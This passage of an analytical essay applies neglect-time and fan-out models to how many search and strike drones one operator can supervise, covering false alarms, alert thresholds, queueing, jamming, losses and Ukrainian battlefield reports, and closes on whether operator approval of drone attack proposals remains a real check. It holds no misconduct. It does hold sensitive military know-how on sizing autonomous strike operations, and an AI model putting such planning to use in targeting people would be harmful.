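This was partly due to the task, since there were only five buildings to search and the remaining mines became harder to find and less important to clear. The second person did make the work easier. In the larger task, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a person working alone, and reported 27% less time pressure.

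Many pairs divided the work by type, with one person searching for bombs and the other clearing mines. Pairs that specialised more tended to find more mines, with a correlation of 0.89. However, Whetten and colleagues measured specialisation by the difference in how many mine-clearing robots each person used. A pair in which one person ran many of these robots would score highly on specialisation and find more mines anyway, so the correlation doesn't show that dividing the work was the cause.

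Whetten and colleagues then used a simulation to study what operators could do with spare time. They modelled robots that each needed 10% of an operator's attention, which gives a fan-out of ten. Total performance was highest when the operator had only five robots, because the operator could spend the extra time raising each robot's performance well above the minimum. Two operators with five robots each also did better than one with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% for communication overhead.

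The settings favour this result. In each cycle, a robot gains a tenth of its maximum performance while the operator is helping it and loses the same amount while alone. With ten robots, the operator only has time to repeat this cycle, so no robot ever gets above 10% of its maximum. With five, the operator can help each robot gain more than it loses, so its performance keeps climbing. Spare time would help much less if the robots already worked near their maximum when the operator was fully busy. The comparison between one operator and two also keeps the number of robots at ten, so the better result takes twice as many people.

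## What the models predict for drones that detect targets onboard

An operator who searches for targets in a drone's live video has to watch the video almost constantly. If a parked vehicle stays in the picture for five seconds, an operator who looks away for longer may never see it. Neglect time (NT) is therefore close to zero and fan-out is close to one, however well the autopilot flies.

With onboard detection, the operator only has to answer alerts. NT is then the average time a drone searches before it sends an alert, and interaction time (IT) is the time the operator needs to judge the alert.

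### Answering alerts instead of watching video

As an invented example, suppose each drone searches for an average of 300 seconds between alerts and the operator judges each alert in 20 seconds. Fan-out is then 1 + 300/20, or 16. If the software raises more false alarms, so that each drone searches for an average of only 60 seconds between alerts, fan-out falls to 1 + 60/20, or 4, even though the drones' flying and the operator's speed haven't changed.

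Both results assume that no two alerts coincide. If alerts arrive at random, the queue formula predicts that an operator with 16 drones would be busy 86% of the time and that the average alert would wait 54 seconds. An operator kept at or below 70% utilisation could supervise 12 drones in the quiet case and three in the busy one. The evidence for the 70% limit is weak, but designers use it. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013), a study of how to divide an operator's time between surveillance tasks, took 70% as the ideal and prescribed a rest whenever utilisation passed 85%.

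The operator takes longer to judge each alert when the picture is poorer. The image may be blurred, the vehicle may be half under a tree, or jamming may have degraded the video, so the operator has to study the picture or ask for another look. The table shows the effect.

| Average search between alerts | Time to judge an alert | Fan-out | Most drones at 70% utilisation | Average wait with that many |
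|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 s | 20 s | 16 | 12 | 28 s |
| 300 s | 40 s | 8 | 6 | 36 s |
| 300 s | 60 s | 6 | 4 | 39 s |
| 60 s | 20 s | 4 | 3 | 12 s |
| 60 s | 40 s | 2 | 2 | 16 s |
| 60 s | 60 s | 2 | 1 | 0 s |

An operator can't always reduce the team when conditions get worse, because the drones are already in the air. With 12 drones out, doubling the time per alert from 20 to 40 seconds raises the operator's utilisation from 69% to 96% and the average wait from 28 to 159 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second would travel about 1.6 kilometres in 159 seconds.

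These waits also depend on what a drone does after it sends an alert. The queue formula assumes that the drone stops searching, for example to circle the possible target, until the operator answers. If it keeps searching instead, new alerts arrive however many are already waiting, like the new threat areas in Nehme's simulation. Each drone then takes 20 seconds of the operator's time in every 300, so even a perfect schedule allows only 15 drones, and 70% utilisation allows ten. With ten drones, the average wait is 40 seconds, compared with 19 if they stop and circle. Drones that keep searching cover more ground, but they may be far from the target by the time the operator looks at the picture.

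These predictions assume that the operator leaves the drones alone between alerts. An operator who doesn't trust the software might open each drone's video for ten seconds every minute to check for missed targets. With 300 seconds between alerts, that adds four checks, or 40 seconds, to the 20 seconds spent on the alert. Each drone then needs 60 of every 320 seconds, and fan-out drops from 16 to five.

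In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) attributes the overestimates of older fan-out models to this kind of behaviour. Neglect time in those models mixes what the robot can do with how the operator chooses to divide attention. Perkins measures the two separately, which gives a potential fan-out under ideal conditions and an actual fan-out that depends on how well the operator's habits match the robot's abilities. In three experiments, this approach predicted measured fan-out significantly better than the older models did. In the example, potential fan-out is 16 and actual fan-out is 5. Better detection software would raise actual fan-out only if the operator came to trust it.

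### The demand made by false alarms

The original neglect tolerance model has no false alarms, so every interaction helps the robot. Mohan Rajesh Elara, a robotics researcher in Singapore who publishes under both Mohan and Elara, worked with several colleagues to extend the model to interactions that go wrong. *Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions* (Elara, 2011) calls these false alarm interactions and defines two measures of their effect, false alarm time and false alarm demand.

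The idea can be adapted to search drones by treating the checking of false alarms as extra work attached to each real target. Let FAT be the time the operator spends on false alarms for every real alert, and let NT now be the total time a drone searches between real alerts. Then:

FO = 1 + NT / (IT + FAT)

If a drone sends an alert after every 300 seconds of searching and one alert in ten is real, it searches for 3,000 seconds per real alert. The operator spends 20 seconds on the real alert and 180 seconds on the nine false ones. The false alarms reduce fan-out from 151 (1 + 3,000/20) to 16 (1 + 3,000/200).

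That is the same answer as before, because the 300 seconds already included false alarms. The longer calculation shows how much a better detector could gain. A designer who added 180 seconds of false alarm time to the 300 seconds would count the false alarms twice and wrongly get a fan-out of two.

In *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions*, Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues (2010) tested the extended model on real and simulated humanoid soccer robots, which are very different from drones. People operated the robots either by remote control or with some autonomy. The measured false alarm demand and performance largely agreed with the model's predictions. The more complex task led to more false alarm demand and worse performance. The researchers describe both relationships as proportional, but they compared only two tasks, which is too few to show much more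 than the direction of each relationship.

Elara, Calderon and colleagues (2010) added false alarm demand to the fan-out calculation in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, and predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case they tried. Some drop was inevitable because false alarms can only add to the operator's work, so a better test is whether the extended model predicts more accurately than the original. In *Extended neglect tolerance model & human robot teams*, Elara, Calderon and Zhou (2011) found that the extended model was more accurate for a service robot that helps a person walk. Their earlier tests had let performance fall to 50% of its peak before the operator had to step in, and this one set the limit at 80%, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a lenient threshold.

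These results support counting false alarms in any estimate of fan-out. They give little idea of how large the effect would be for drones, because the errors arose while people were directing soccer and service robots, which is a different job from judging pictures from a dozen aircraft.

### Missed targets and the alert threshold

A detector typically gives each object in the image a score for how much it resembles a target, and sends an alert if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but also removes alerts for real targets with low scores, such as a vehicle under a camouflage net.

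In the next example, each drone flies over two real targets per hour of searching. The operator takes 20 seconds per alert, always judges correctly, and supervises as many drones as a 70% utilisation limit allows. The drones stop searching while they wait for an answer. The detection rates are invented too.

| Alert threshold | Targets detected | Average search between alerts | Drones | Targets found per hour | Targets missed per hour |
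|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 60 s | 3 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Medium | 75% | 150 s | 6 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| High | 60% | 300 s | 12 | 12.4 | 8.3 |

The high threshold finds the most targets because it lets the operator run four times as many drones, which cover about five times as much ground. That would suit a force searching a large area for any targets it can find. It would be a bad choice for checking a road before a convoy uses it, because the drones would miss four vehicles in ten instead of one in ten.

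Raising the detection threshold from low to high increases the predicted fan-out from 4 to 16, even though the detector finds a smaller share of the targets. A broken detector that never sent an alert would have an infinite neglect time, and the equation would put no limit on the number of drones. An experimenter can see that a ground robot stuck behind a rock has stopped making progress, but a drone that flies over a tank without detecting it continues its search pattern, and the log shows several more minutes of successful neglect.

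If the performance threshold in the definition of neglect time (NT) is applied strictly, the time between alerts can stand in for NT only when the detector is good enough for the mission. If a commander wants a search that detects at least 80% of targets, a drone that detects 60% is below the threshold from the moment it starts, so its NT is zero however rarely it sends an alert. Checking whether the detector is good enough requires knowing what was on the ground, either by placing targets for a test or by reviewing recorded video afterwards, and neither method warns the operator during the mission.

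Software can suppress real targets in other ways. *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) describes the common practice of keeping an alarm off the operator's list until it has recurred often enough, and warns that this may hide a true alarm that occurs only once. A drone that passes a vehicle once may produce such an alarm. The paper also describes proposed software that learns from the alarms an operator dismisses and stops showing similar ones. If the operator dismisses a real target by mistake, this software might then hide similar targets.

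*Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) proposes reducing the time robots spend waiting by letting each one decide whether to join the operator's queue or carry on without help. A drone could use the same approach when the queue is long, taking another picture of a doubtful target before asking the operator to check it. Whether this is wise depends on how long the target will stay where it is.

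A low threshold can also lead operators to miss targets, because people respond differently to alerts that are usually wrong. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a task that resembled flying while a cockpit display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the warnings became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the flying task. In a fan-out test, that change could look like an improvement, because the operator would spend less time on each alert and have more left for other drones. *Characterizing Human Performance*, a slide deck from Sandia National Laboratories, reports that analysts who see many false alarms develop a bias towards "no threat". An operator with that bias may dismiss a real target that the detector has found.

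Misses can hurt the operator's other work more than false alarms do. Zhao et al. (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, drew on two earlier studies of people who did another task while a vehicle drove itself. Both kinds of error seemed to hurt performance on the other task, but misses appeared to hurt it more. One plausible reason is that people who can't rely on an alarm have to keep checking. If so, operators might not reach the fan-out of 16 predicted for a high threshold, because those who knew about the misses would go back to looking at the video.

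### Ratios reported from Ukraine

Ukrainian units already have one person running several drones. In most published accounts, automatic flight reduces the operator's workload, but a person still identifies the targets.

Cargo drones don't need to find a target. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), the operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, but it doesn't say how many drones each operator runs. Deliveries could have doubled because the battalion had more drones or flew more often, so the figure doesn't measure fan-out.

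Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, relaying the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka, reports that the bomber unit Lasar's Group uses route-planning software to assign up to five bombers to one pilot. Targets can be 35 to 60 kilometres away, more than 25 minutes' flight in each direction, and the pilot connects to each bomber for only a few minutes to aim its strike. The article doesn't mention any onboard detection.

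The equation suggests that this pilot could handle more than five bombers. If each strike takes three minutes (an assumed figure) and each bomber flies by itself for 50 minutes, fan-out is 17. The limit would be five if each flight took 12.5 minutes of the pilot's time. Take-offs, landings and reloading could account for some of that. The unit may also have only five bombers to send, or may want to leave the pilot some spare time. "Up to five" describes how the unit organises its raids, and nobody has shown that a pilot couldn't handle a sixth.

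Sine Engineering's Pasika system automates flight, but the operator still has to identify the targets. A Ukrainian operator quoted in The Straits Times says the system has been very effective against massed assaults, but the account gives no ratio of operators to drones.

The company also sells modules that let a small Mavic drone fly to an observation point, work there for 30 to 40 minutes and return, while the pilot only turns the camera. Euromaidan Press says one operator can therefore run several. One pilot can fly several this way, but if the pilot also has to search the video, several drones in position at once need several people to watch. The pilot could stagger the flights, so that one drone is in position while the others travel, or point the cameras at places that are unlikely to change quickly.

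Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, comes closest to automating the whole sequence, though accounts differ on who finds the target. Several outlets relayed a Wall Street Journal report of September 2025. UNITED24 Media's version says that Swarmer's software enables drones to identify targets. The more detailed version in Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288* says that an operator gives the drones a zone to search and the command to engage when an enemy position is spotted, but not who spots it. The Straits Times says that the operator finds the target with a scout drone and that two bombers then engage it automatically. It is clearer that the drones then decide which of them will release the bombs and when. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025) adds the company's claim that the drones can adjust if a battery runs low.

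The ratios for Swarmer come from the company and from an officer whose unit uses the software. He typically flies three drones and says other units have flown eight, while the company has tested 25. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center also reports that each mission involves three people, one of whom is a planner. A typical mission therefore needs one person per drone, even though one operator flies all three. According to Firstpost, a Ukrainian officer said the software had cut the number of operators needed by two-thirds. If he meant these missions, the same work used to take nine people, so one person per drone is still a large reduction in staff.

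One system for shooting down drones detects targets onboard. Euromaidan Press reports that a module from The Fourth Law scans the sky, detects targets at twice the range of the human eye and marks attacking Shahed drones on the pilot's screen. The pilot then flies the interceptor towards the target. Because each interceptor needs its own pilot for that part of the flight, detection makes the pilot more effective but doesn't increase the number of drones they can manage.

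None of these accounts describes the case in the calculation, where one person waits for alerts from a dozen drones that are all searching by themselves. So their ratios can't confirm or refute the predicted 16 or 12.

### Drones launched, drones supervised and decisions made at once

The equation fits a staggered series of flights better than it fits a search. If a drone flies by itself for 17 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual control, fan-out is 1 + 17/3, or 6.7, so one operator can manage six.

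The operator launches the drones three minutes apart. Drone A needs manual control from minute 17 to minute 20, drone B from 20 to 23, and so on until drone F finishes at minute 35. If a ground crew sends drone A out again at minute 20, it next needs the operator at minute 37, two minutes after drone F finishes. A seventh drone would need the operator until minute 38, so drone A would have to wait.

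This schedule works because flight times are fairly predictable, whereas nobody can arrange for targets to appear three minutes apart. It also requires the drones to arrive separately. If all six took off together, they would all need the operator at minute 17, and the last would wait 15 minutes. A force that wants its bombers to strike at the same moment gets little benefit from the long automatic flight, because they all need someone to aim them at the same time.

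If the drones don't return, the operator could keep launching one every three minutes until the supply ran out. That makes 20 drones an hour, with six or seven in the air at any time and one under manual control. A news report could fairly give any of these figures as the number of drones the operator runs.

The number of drones launched is the weakest evidence of how many one operator can supervise. The Straits Times mentions Russian commentators' accounts of Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones on a narrow front, but such strikes could be flown with one pilot per drone if enough pilots were available. Launching can also take people away from other work. An officer in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade told Oboronka that automated launches from ground robots require more people.

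Fan-out estimates how many drones one operator can supervise, including those that need nothing at the moment but could request attention at any time. The estimate holds only if the operator can respond to those requests soon enough.

An operator can usually make only one decision at a time, but that decision can commit several drones. When a Swarmer operator commands three drones to engage, the drones determine which of them will drop the bombs. For that command, the three drones count as one robot in the fan-out equation. Perkins found that high fan-out required directing robots in groups, but that operators were then less able to observe and direct individual robots. An operator with four groups of three drones might have only four sets of alerts to answer, but might not notice that one drone had gone to the wrong field.

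## Where the assumptions fail in combat

The predictions of 12 or 16 search drones per operator assume that alerts arrive independently, conditions stay steady, the radio link works, a late answer still helps, and the operator can concentrate. Some of these assumptions come from the original equation and others from the queue formula. In combat, an enemy has good reason to make all of them false.

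### Alerts that arrive together

The queue formula assumes that drones send alerts independently, but drones that search the same ground tend to find the same enemy. Suppose ten drones reach an enemy column and send alerts at once, and the operator needs 20 seconds for each. The first drone gets an answer immediately and the tenth waits 180 seconds. The average wait is 90 seconds, whereas the formula gives 19 seconds for ten drones that each search for 300 seconds between alerts. If the tenth drone keeps flying at 20 metres per second, it is 3.6 kilometres away when the operator opens its picture, and flying back takes another three minutes.

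An hourly average does not show whether alerts arrived together. Answering ten alerts at 20 seconds each takes 200 seconds, less than 6% of an hour, so an operator with no other alerts that hour would look almost idle even if all ten arrived at once. A fan-out estimate based on average times is therefore too high when alerts bunch, and the error is largest when the enemy appears in force.

The enemy can also choose when to attack. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, describes Russian troops who wait until Ukrainian surveillance is weak and the weather is bad, then rush forward on buggies, motorbikes and sometimes armoured vehicles. A defender's drones would then report many targets within minutes, and the weather would make each picture harder to judge. Air defence crews face a similar problem. Donald Hill (Гілл), in *Україна вибудовує нову оборону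 від дронів*, a Ukrainian-language overview of the war, reports that a second Shahed attack drone hit a gun crew that was firing at the first.

Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, examined the same problem for self-driving vehicles that sometimes need a remote driver. They took an average intervention time of 161 seconds from an earlier study of off-road driving. At that average, if four vehicles need help from one operator at once, the last waits more than eight minutes.

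A simulation such as Nehme's can still accept any pattern of arrivals, including bunches. Ten alerts may also require fewer than ten decisions. If software recognises that the drones have photographed the same three vehicles, the operator has only three decisions to make, and the last waits only 40 seconds. But the software might treat two similar vehicles as one and remove a real target from the list.

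### A neglect time that goes out of date

A neglect time measured in trials reflects how a detector performed against the targets in those trials. In a commentary for RUSI, Drake quotes Justin Bronk and Jack Watling, who wrote in 2024 that drones need new software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks because the enemy keeps improving its countermeasures. Drake adds that each update requires more training and gives a busy operator more to think about, so interaction time may change too.

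Camouflage raises the estimated fan-out, and decoys lower it. Watling describes Russian soldiers who infiltrate in groups of two to five, holding thermal sheeting away from their bodies to hide their heat. If the sheeting hides them from a detector, the operator receives fewer alerts, so the predicted fan-out rises even though the search has become less effective. Watling's account shows that soldiers try this, but not how often detection software would miss them.

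Decoys produce more alerts, and a good decoy also takes longer to judge. Suppose an operator supervises 12 drones under a plan that assumes each drone goes 300 seconds between alerts and each alert takes 20 seconds to handle. If enemy decoys cut the time between alerts to 150 seconds and raise the handling time to 40 seconds, fan-out falls from 16 to 4, and a drone's average wait for the operator rises from 28 seconds to almost five minutes.

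The air war over Ukraine shows how fast conditions can change. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), Censor.NET's summary of an analysis by the Ukrainian outlet Texty. Ukraine began shooting down fewer drones, which the analysts blame on its leaders' failure to foresee the jets. Faster drones reduce the number a defender can handle, even if the defender's software and skill stay the same. Suppose a defender spots attackers ten kilometres away and needs 20 seconds to deal with each. At 50 metres per second, they take 200 seconds to arrive, which is enough time to deal with ten. At 125 metres per second, they take 80 seconds, which is enough for four.

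Adaptation can also work in the operator's favour. Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces have learned to counter the infiltration tactics. The equation still works after such changes if someone measures the times again. A unit can get the new alert rate from its own logs within days, but it needs much longer to find out how many targets the detector now misses.

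### Neglect imposed by jamming

An operator can interrupt other work to help a drone while the link is working, but not while it is jammed. Ukrainska Pravda's *A shield against FPV drones* (2025) explains that a jammer broadcasts a stronger signal on the frequencies that carry the operator's commands, and that the drone then crashes or, if it is able to, returns to base. A drone that could search alone for an hour with a working link may last only seconds under jamming.

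Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in 2024 and 2025 on a Ukrainian team that flew first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers through video goggles. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he writes that 43% of the team's sorties hit the intended target, according to statistics he kept. Enemy jamming brought down 31%. Unannounced jamming by their own side accounted for about 3%, and interference from other drones for at least another 3%.

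These figures come from one team that flew cheap drones, sometimes under orders to enter areas where jamming was almost certain. Other units could do much better or worse. But the team had a pilot for every drone, so the losses can't be explained by pilots dividing their attention among several drones.

A shortage of radio channels can limit the number of drones before the operator's attention does. Jajcay writes that as many as a dozen teams competed for a handful of frequencies, and that his team sometimes waited half an hour for one. If each drone needs its own channel, an operator with a fan-out of 12 and two free channels can fly only two. RUSI's commentary on the British investment plan says that software for managing signals within a group of drones has eased this problem.

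Jamming also makes alerts arrive in bunches. Suppose ten drones lose contact for five minutes but keep searching, and each circles when it detects something. If each drone averages 300 seconds between alerts, about six will be waiting when the link returns, and the last will wait another 100 seconds. During the outage, the operator sees no alerts and could conclude that the drones have found nothing, unless the display shows that the link is down.

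The estimate is too high in all these cases, unless the drone can operate without the link. Ukrainska Pravda reports that some radio-controlled drones change frequency in flight, keep following a target after losing contact, or navigate by themselves. An executive at a Ukrainian maker of jamming equipment checked the article's technical details, but the article gives no success rates for these features.

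Nickerson and Skiena suggest two ways to deal with gaps in radio coverage such as tunnels. A planner can arrange for the vehicles to need nothing from the operator while out of contact, or space them so that one is always in range and relays messages to the rest. Both work best when the gaps are predictable, but an enemy can switch on a jammer at any time. Relaying also occupies drones, so if two of an operator's 12 drones carry relays, only ten can search.

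### Drones and targets that are gone

A neglect curve can include sudden failures, since it is an average over many trips. The recovery curve is harder to adapt because it assumes that the operator can restore the robot's performance by interacting with it, which is impossible if the enemy has shot the drone down.

Losses can be very high. Fried's *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield* puts the interception rate for long-range one-way attack drones at 70% to 90%. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites a RUSI study's figure that about 10% of attacking drones get through even when Russian defences are saturated or broken. Ukraine's General Staff claims that Ukrainian forces shot down nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones over three months and 80% in some attacks, according to UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down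 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones*. These figures are for long-range strike drones, which cross far more defended territory than a drone searching near the front, so they can't be used as a loss rate for search drones.

Targets can also disappear before the operator responds. Suppose each target stays in view for an average of 60 seconds and is equally likely to leave at any moment. After 20 seconds 72% are still in view, and after 180 seconds only 5% are. If ten alerts arrive at once and the operator spends 20 seconds on each, an average of 3.4 of the ten targets will still be in view when the operator gets to them. The operator has still answered every alert, so the team's size would look manageable in a log of alerts and responses.

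Replacing lost drones takes the operator's attention, even though there are fewer to watch in the meantime. If each of 12 drones lasts an average of 30 minutes and the operator spends a minute getting each replacement into the search, replacements take 40% of the operator's time. Alerts already took 69%, which brings the total to 109%, so one person can't keep 12 in the air. A ground crew could handle the replacements instead, but that would require more people per drone.

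A team that has just lost robots may also feel harder to supervise than its new size suggests. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people a series of seven-second clips of simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the person had to name its colour and rate their workload. When the group had shrunk by two since the previous clip, people generally rated their workload the same as or higher than when its size hadn't changed. Accuracy hardly differed. The effect was modest, and watching short clips is very different from commanding drones, but the result suggests that workload doesn't fall as soon as drones are lost.

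A modeller can allow for losses by setting a lost drone's performance to zero and counting only the targets still there when the operator responds. The calculation then needs the rate at which drones are lost and the typical time a target stays in view, both of which depend on the enemy.

### Operators in danger

The fan-out studies measured the interaction times of people sitting at computers in safe places. Watling reports that Russian forces use drones to find Ukrainian drone pilots, then strike them with artillery, glide bombs and other weapons. The strikes are meant to push the pilots back so that their drones cannot reach as far beyond the front. Russian infiltration helps because pilots expose themselves when they search for the infiltrators.

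ChinaTalk's *WarTalk*, an interview with the analyst Rob Lee, describes soldiers in front-line positions as constantly on edge and unable to go outside. Operators further back may be under less strain. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that front-line units often have 50% to 60% of their authorised strength, and some as little as 30%. RUSI notes that each Ukrainian drone operator relies on drivers, engineers and specialists in communications, electronic warfare and bomb assembly. In a unit at half strength, the operator may also have to do some of that work.

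None of this evidence measures how much longer a frightened or tired person takes to judge an alert, but even an increase from 20 to 25 seconds would raise the average wait with 12 drones from 28 to 49 seconds. The 70% limit would then allow ten drones instead of 12. If other duties take a fifth of the operator's time, fan-out drops from 16 to 12 even on a perfect schedule. An operator who takes cover for two minutes comes back to about four waiting alerts.

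As Drake argues, one-to-many control exposes fewer people near the front, but it also makes each operator a more valuable target. A strike that kills an operator supervising 12 drones leaves all 12 unsupervised, rather than just one.

Results from field exercises are more favourable to the models' defenders. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied people commanding mixed swarms at US Army urban training sites in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In the final exercise, which used more than 100 vehicles, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from body-worn sensors. According to IEEE Spectrum, only 3% of the estimates showed overload, usually when the commander had to create several new tactics at once or check which vehicles were ready to launch. Adams concluded that the number of robots may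 matter less than earlier theories suggested. RUSI likewise considers the 2007 limit of five vehicles outdated, since one person can now control 100.

The commanders in these exercises directed tactics for groups of vehicles, so they did not have to make separate decisions for each of the 100 vehicles. They also had help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, which describes a system built for the same programme, lists five human roles, including a swarm health engineer and field staff to launch and maintain the vehicles. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* describes challenging temperatures and wind during the exercises, but the commanders were not under real attack.

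According to the same article, the workload estimate frequently crossed the overload threshold for a few minutes at a time. In a battle, those minutes would probably coincide with an enemy attack, when commanders most need new tactics. An average of 3% is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the minutes fell at random.

### Spacing drones out and ranking their alerts

Staggered launches prevent bunching when the planner knows in advance where the drones will need help. If the ten drones in the earlier example arrive at the column 20 seconds apart, none has to wait for the operator. The operator still answers the tenth drone 180 seconds after the first, but it spends that time in transit instead of circling over enemy troops. But the enemy has three minutes' warning before the tenth drone arrives, enough to scatter or switch on a jammer.

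Nickerson and Skiena estimated how much staggered departures delay a group of vehicles. They simulated vehicles that needed a remote driver on certain parts of a route and timed each departure so that no two vehicles needed the driver at once. They then measured effective fan-out, which is the number of vehicles multiplied by the time one vehicle takes alone, divided by the time the whole group takes.

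| Share of route needing the driver | Fan-out from the equation | Achieved on separate routes | Achieved on one shared route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Staggering the vehicles reduced fan-out by about 15% on separate routes and by 20% to 30% on a shared one. The vehicles had to keep to their spacing. The researchers concluded that vehicles had to go one at a time if traffic could push them together, which reduced fan-out to one. Wind or a detour around air defences could push drones together in the same way.

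Ranking alerts by urgency helps when some targets will disappear soon and others won't, but not when all are equally urgent. If two of ten alerts show moving vehicles, answering those two first cuts their average wait from 90 to 10 seconds, while the other eight wait an average of 110. Ranking doesn't reduce the number of drones an operator can supervise, but the total work remains 200 seconds.

The ranking also has to be right, and an enemy who learns that moving vehicles go to the top of the list can distort it by towing decoys. In the experiments by Lewis and colleagues, people given one alarm at a time found no more victims than people who saw the full list, so a ranked list may work better if it leaves the choice to the operator.

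### What the drone does when nobody answers

A safe default tells a drone what to do if the link fails or the operator is too busy. RUSI says it isn't technically hard to make a group of drones re-route or fly home when they meet jamming. This can save the drones, but the operator still hasn't made the decision they needed.

Flying home also reduces the time spent searching. Suppose a drone searches for 40 minutes between jamming incidents, and each incident makes it fly ten minutes home and ten minutes back. It spends a third of its time travelling, so 12 drones do as much searching as eight that never leave. If one jammer sends all 12 home, they also have to be landed and relaunched at about the same time.

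The queue formula assumes that a drone can stay near its target by circling, but many cheap attack drones can't. Jajcay writes that FPV drones can't really hover, fly slowly or linger over a target. Fibre-optic drones, which receive commands through a thin cable, are immune to jamming, but circling could tangle the cable. These drones can land beside a road and wait for hours, which suits an ambush much better than a search.

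A drone could also default to attacking without an answer. That would remove the wait entirely, along with the operator's decision.

### More operators or fewer drones

If a second operator takes half of the ten simultaneous alerts, the last alert waits 80 seconds instead of 180, and the operators find an average of 5.7 targets still in view instead of 3.4. But each operator then supervises five drones instead of ten.

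Operators can respond to alerts sooner if they share drones. Nickerson and Skiena compare operators to staff in a call centre, where any free person takes the next call. If two operators each look after 12 drones, with 300 seconds between alerts from each drone and 20 seconds to handle each alert, the average wait is 28 seconds. If they share all 24, the queue model gives an average wait of 14 seconds. There are still 12 drones per operator, but an alert now waits only when both operators are busy.

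This assumes that either person can judge any alert equally fast. In Whetten's experiment, each person in a pair sharing robots kept over a third fewer robots active than someone working alone. An operator who takes over a colleague's drones would probably do better to take them a few at a time. In Hunt and colleagues' study, people became less accurate when the group grew by eight or more drones from one clip to the next, but coped better when it grew by two. A shared pool of operators also fails if one attack keeps everyone in it busy. Nickerson and Skiena note that call centres guard against this with a backup centre in another region, which for drones would mean operators on a quieter part of the front.

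Grouping drones under one command might avoid the need for more operators. Malloy Aeronautics' *Stop operating drones start commanding swarms* claims that the company's approach lets one operator oversee a self-organising swarm. This is a manufacturer's claim about its own product, and the company concedes that uncrewed systems have so far given their operators a high workload. Grouping would reduce the number of commands, but if ten drones each raised an alert that needed a separate judgement, the operator would still take 200 seconds to deal with them.

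The remaining option is to plan for the worst burst instead of the average load. If all the drones might call at once, the last one waits for the operator to deal with every other drone. The largest team that keeps this wait within an acceptable limit is:

drones per operator = 1 + longest acceptable wait / IT

This is the fan-out equation with the acceptable wait in place of neglect time. As before, fractions round down.

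| Longest acceptable wait | 20 s per alert | 40 s per alert |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 4 drones | 2 drones |
| 120 s | 7 drones | 4 drones |
| 180 s | 10 drones | 5 drones |

If the drones search for an average of 300 seconds between alerts and a target may leave after a minute, this rule allows four drones, compared with 12 under the 70% limit and 16 under the original equation. The rule is cautious because all the drones will rarely send alerts at once. It also allows for the backlog of alerts when a jammer stops or an operator returns from shelter, but not for the time lost before then. With four drones, the operator would be busy about 25% of the time on average, and Nehme's model suggests that people with so little to do are slower to notice problems. A commander could give the operator other work, provided the operator can drop it as soon as alerts arrive.

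## Whether the operator's approval still means anything

Limiting the team to four drones gives the operator time to answer every alert, but the answers may still be wrong. The fan-out equation includes how fast the operator makes decisions but not whether they are correct. A shorter interaction time (IT) therefore raises fan-out, even if it is shorter because the operator has stopped checking.

Suppose the hypothetical robot with a neglect time of 60 seconds and an interaction time of 15 is a drone that proposes an attack each time it calls the operator. Its fan-out is five. If the operator glances at each proposal for five seconds and approves it, fan-out rises to 13. At one second per proposal, it is 61. Under the queue formula, with five drones, cutting the check from 15 seconds to five lowers utilisation from 80% to 37% and the average wait from 19 seconds to two. A better display that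 let the operator judge as well in five seconds as in 15 would produce the same figures as the five-second glance.

An operator's approval is a check only if the operator would have refused a wrong proposal. If the operator approves everything, the software is making the decisions, even though the operator is still formally in the loop.

### What the comparison of automation levels counted

The table lists the experiments that Cummings and colleagues compared in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*. "Operator" means the person made the decisions without help, and "automatic" means the person had no part in them.

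| Vehicles | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most per operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, no further help | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with autopilot | Consent | Operator | 2 |
| Small drones with audible alerts | Operator | Consent | 2 |
| Drones in Ruff and colleagues' study | Consent to exception | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones in Dunlap's study | Consent | Consent | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Consent | Choice of options, or consent | 5 |
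| Search munitions | Automatic | Consent to exception | 8 |
| Aircraft under air traffic control | Exception | Not applicable | 11 |
| Tomahawk missiles | Automatic | Consent | 12 |

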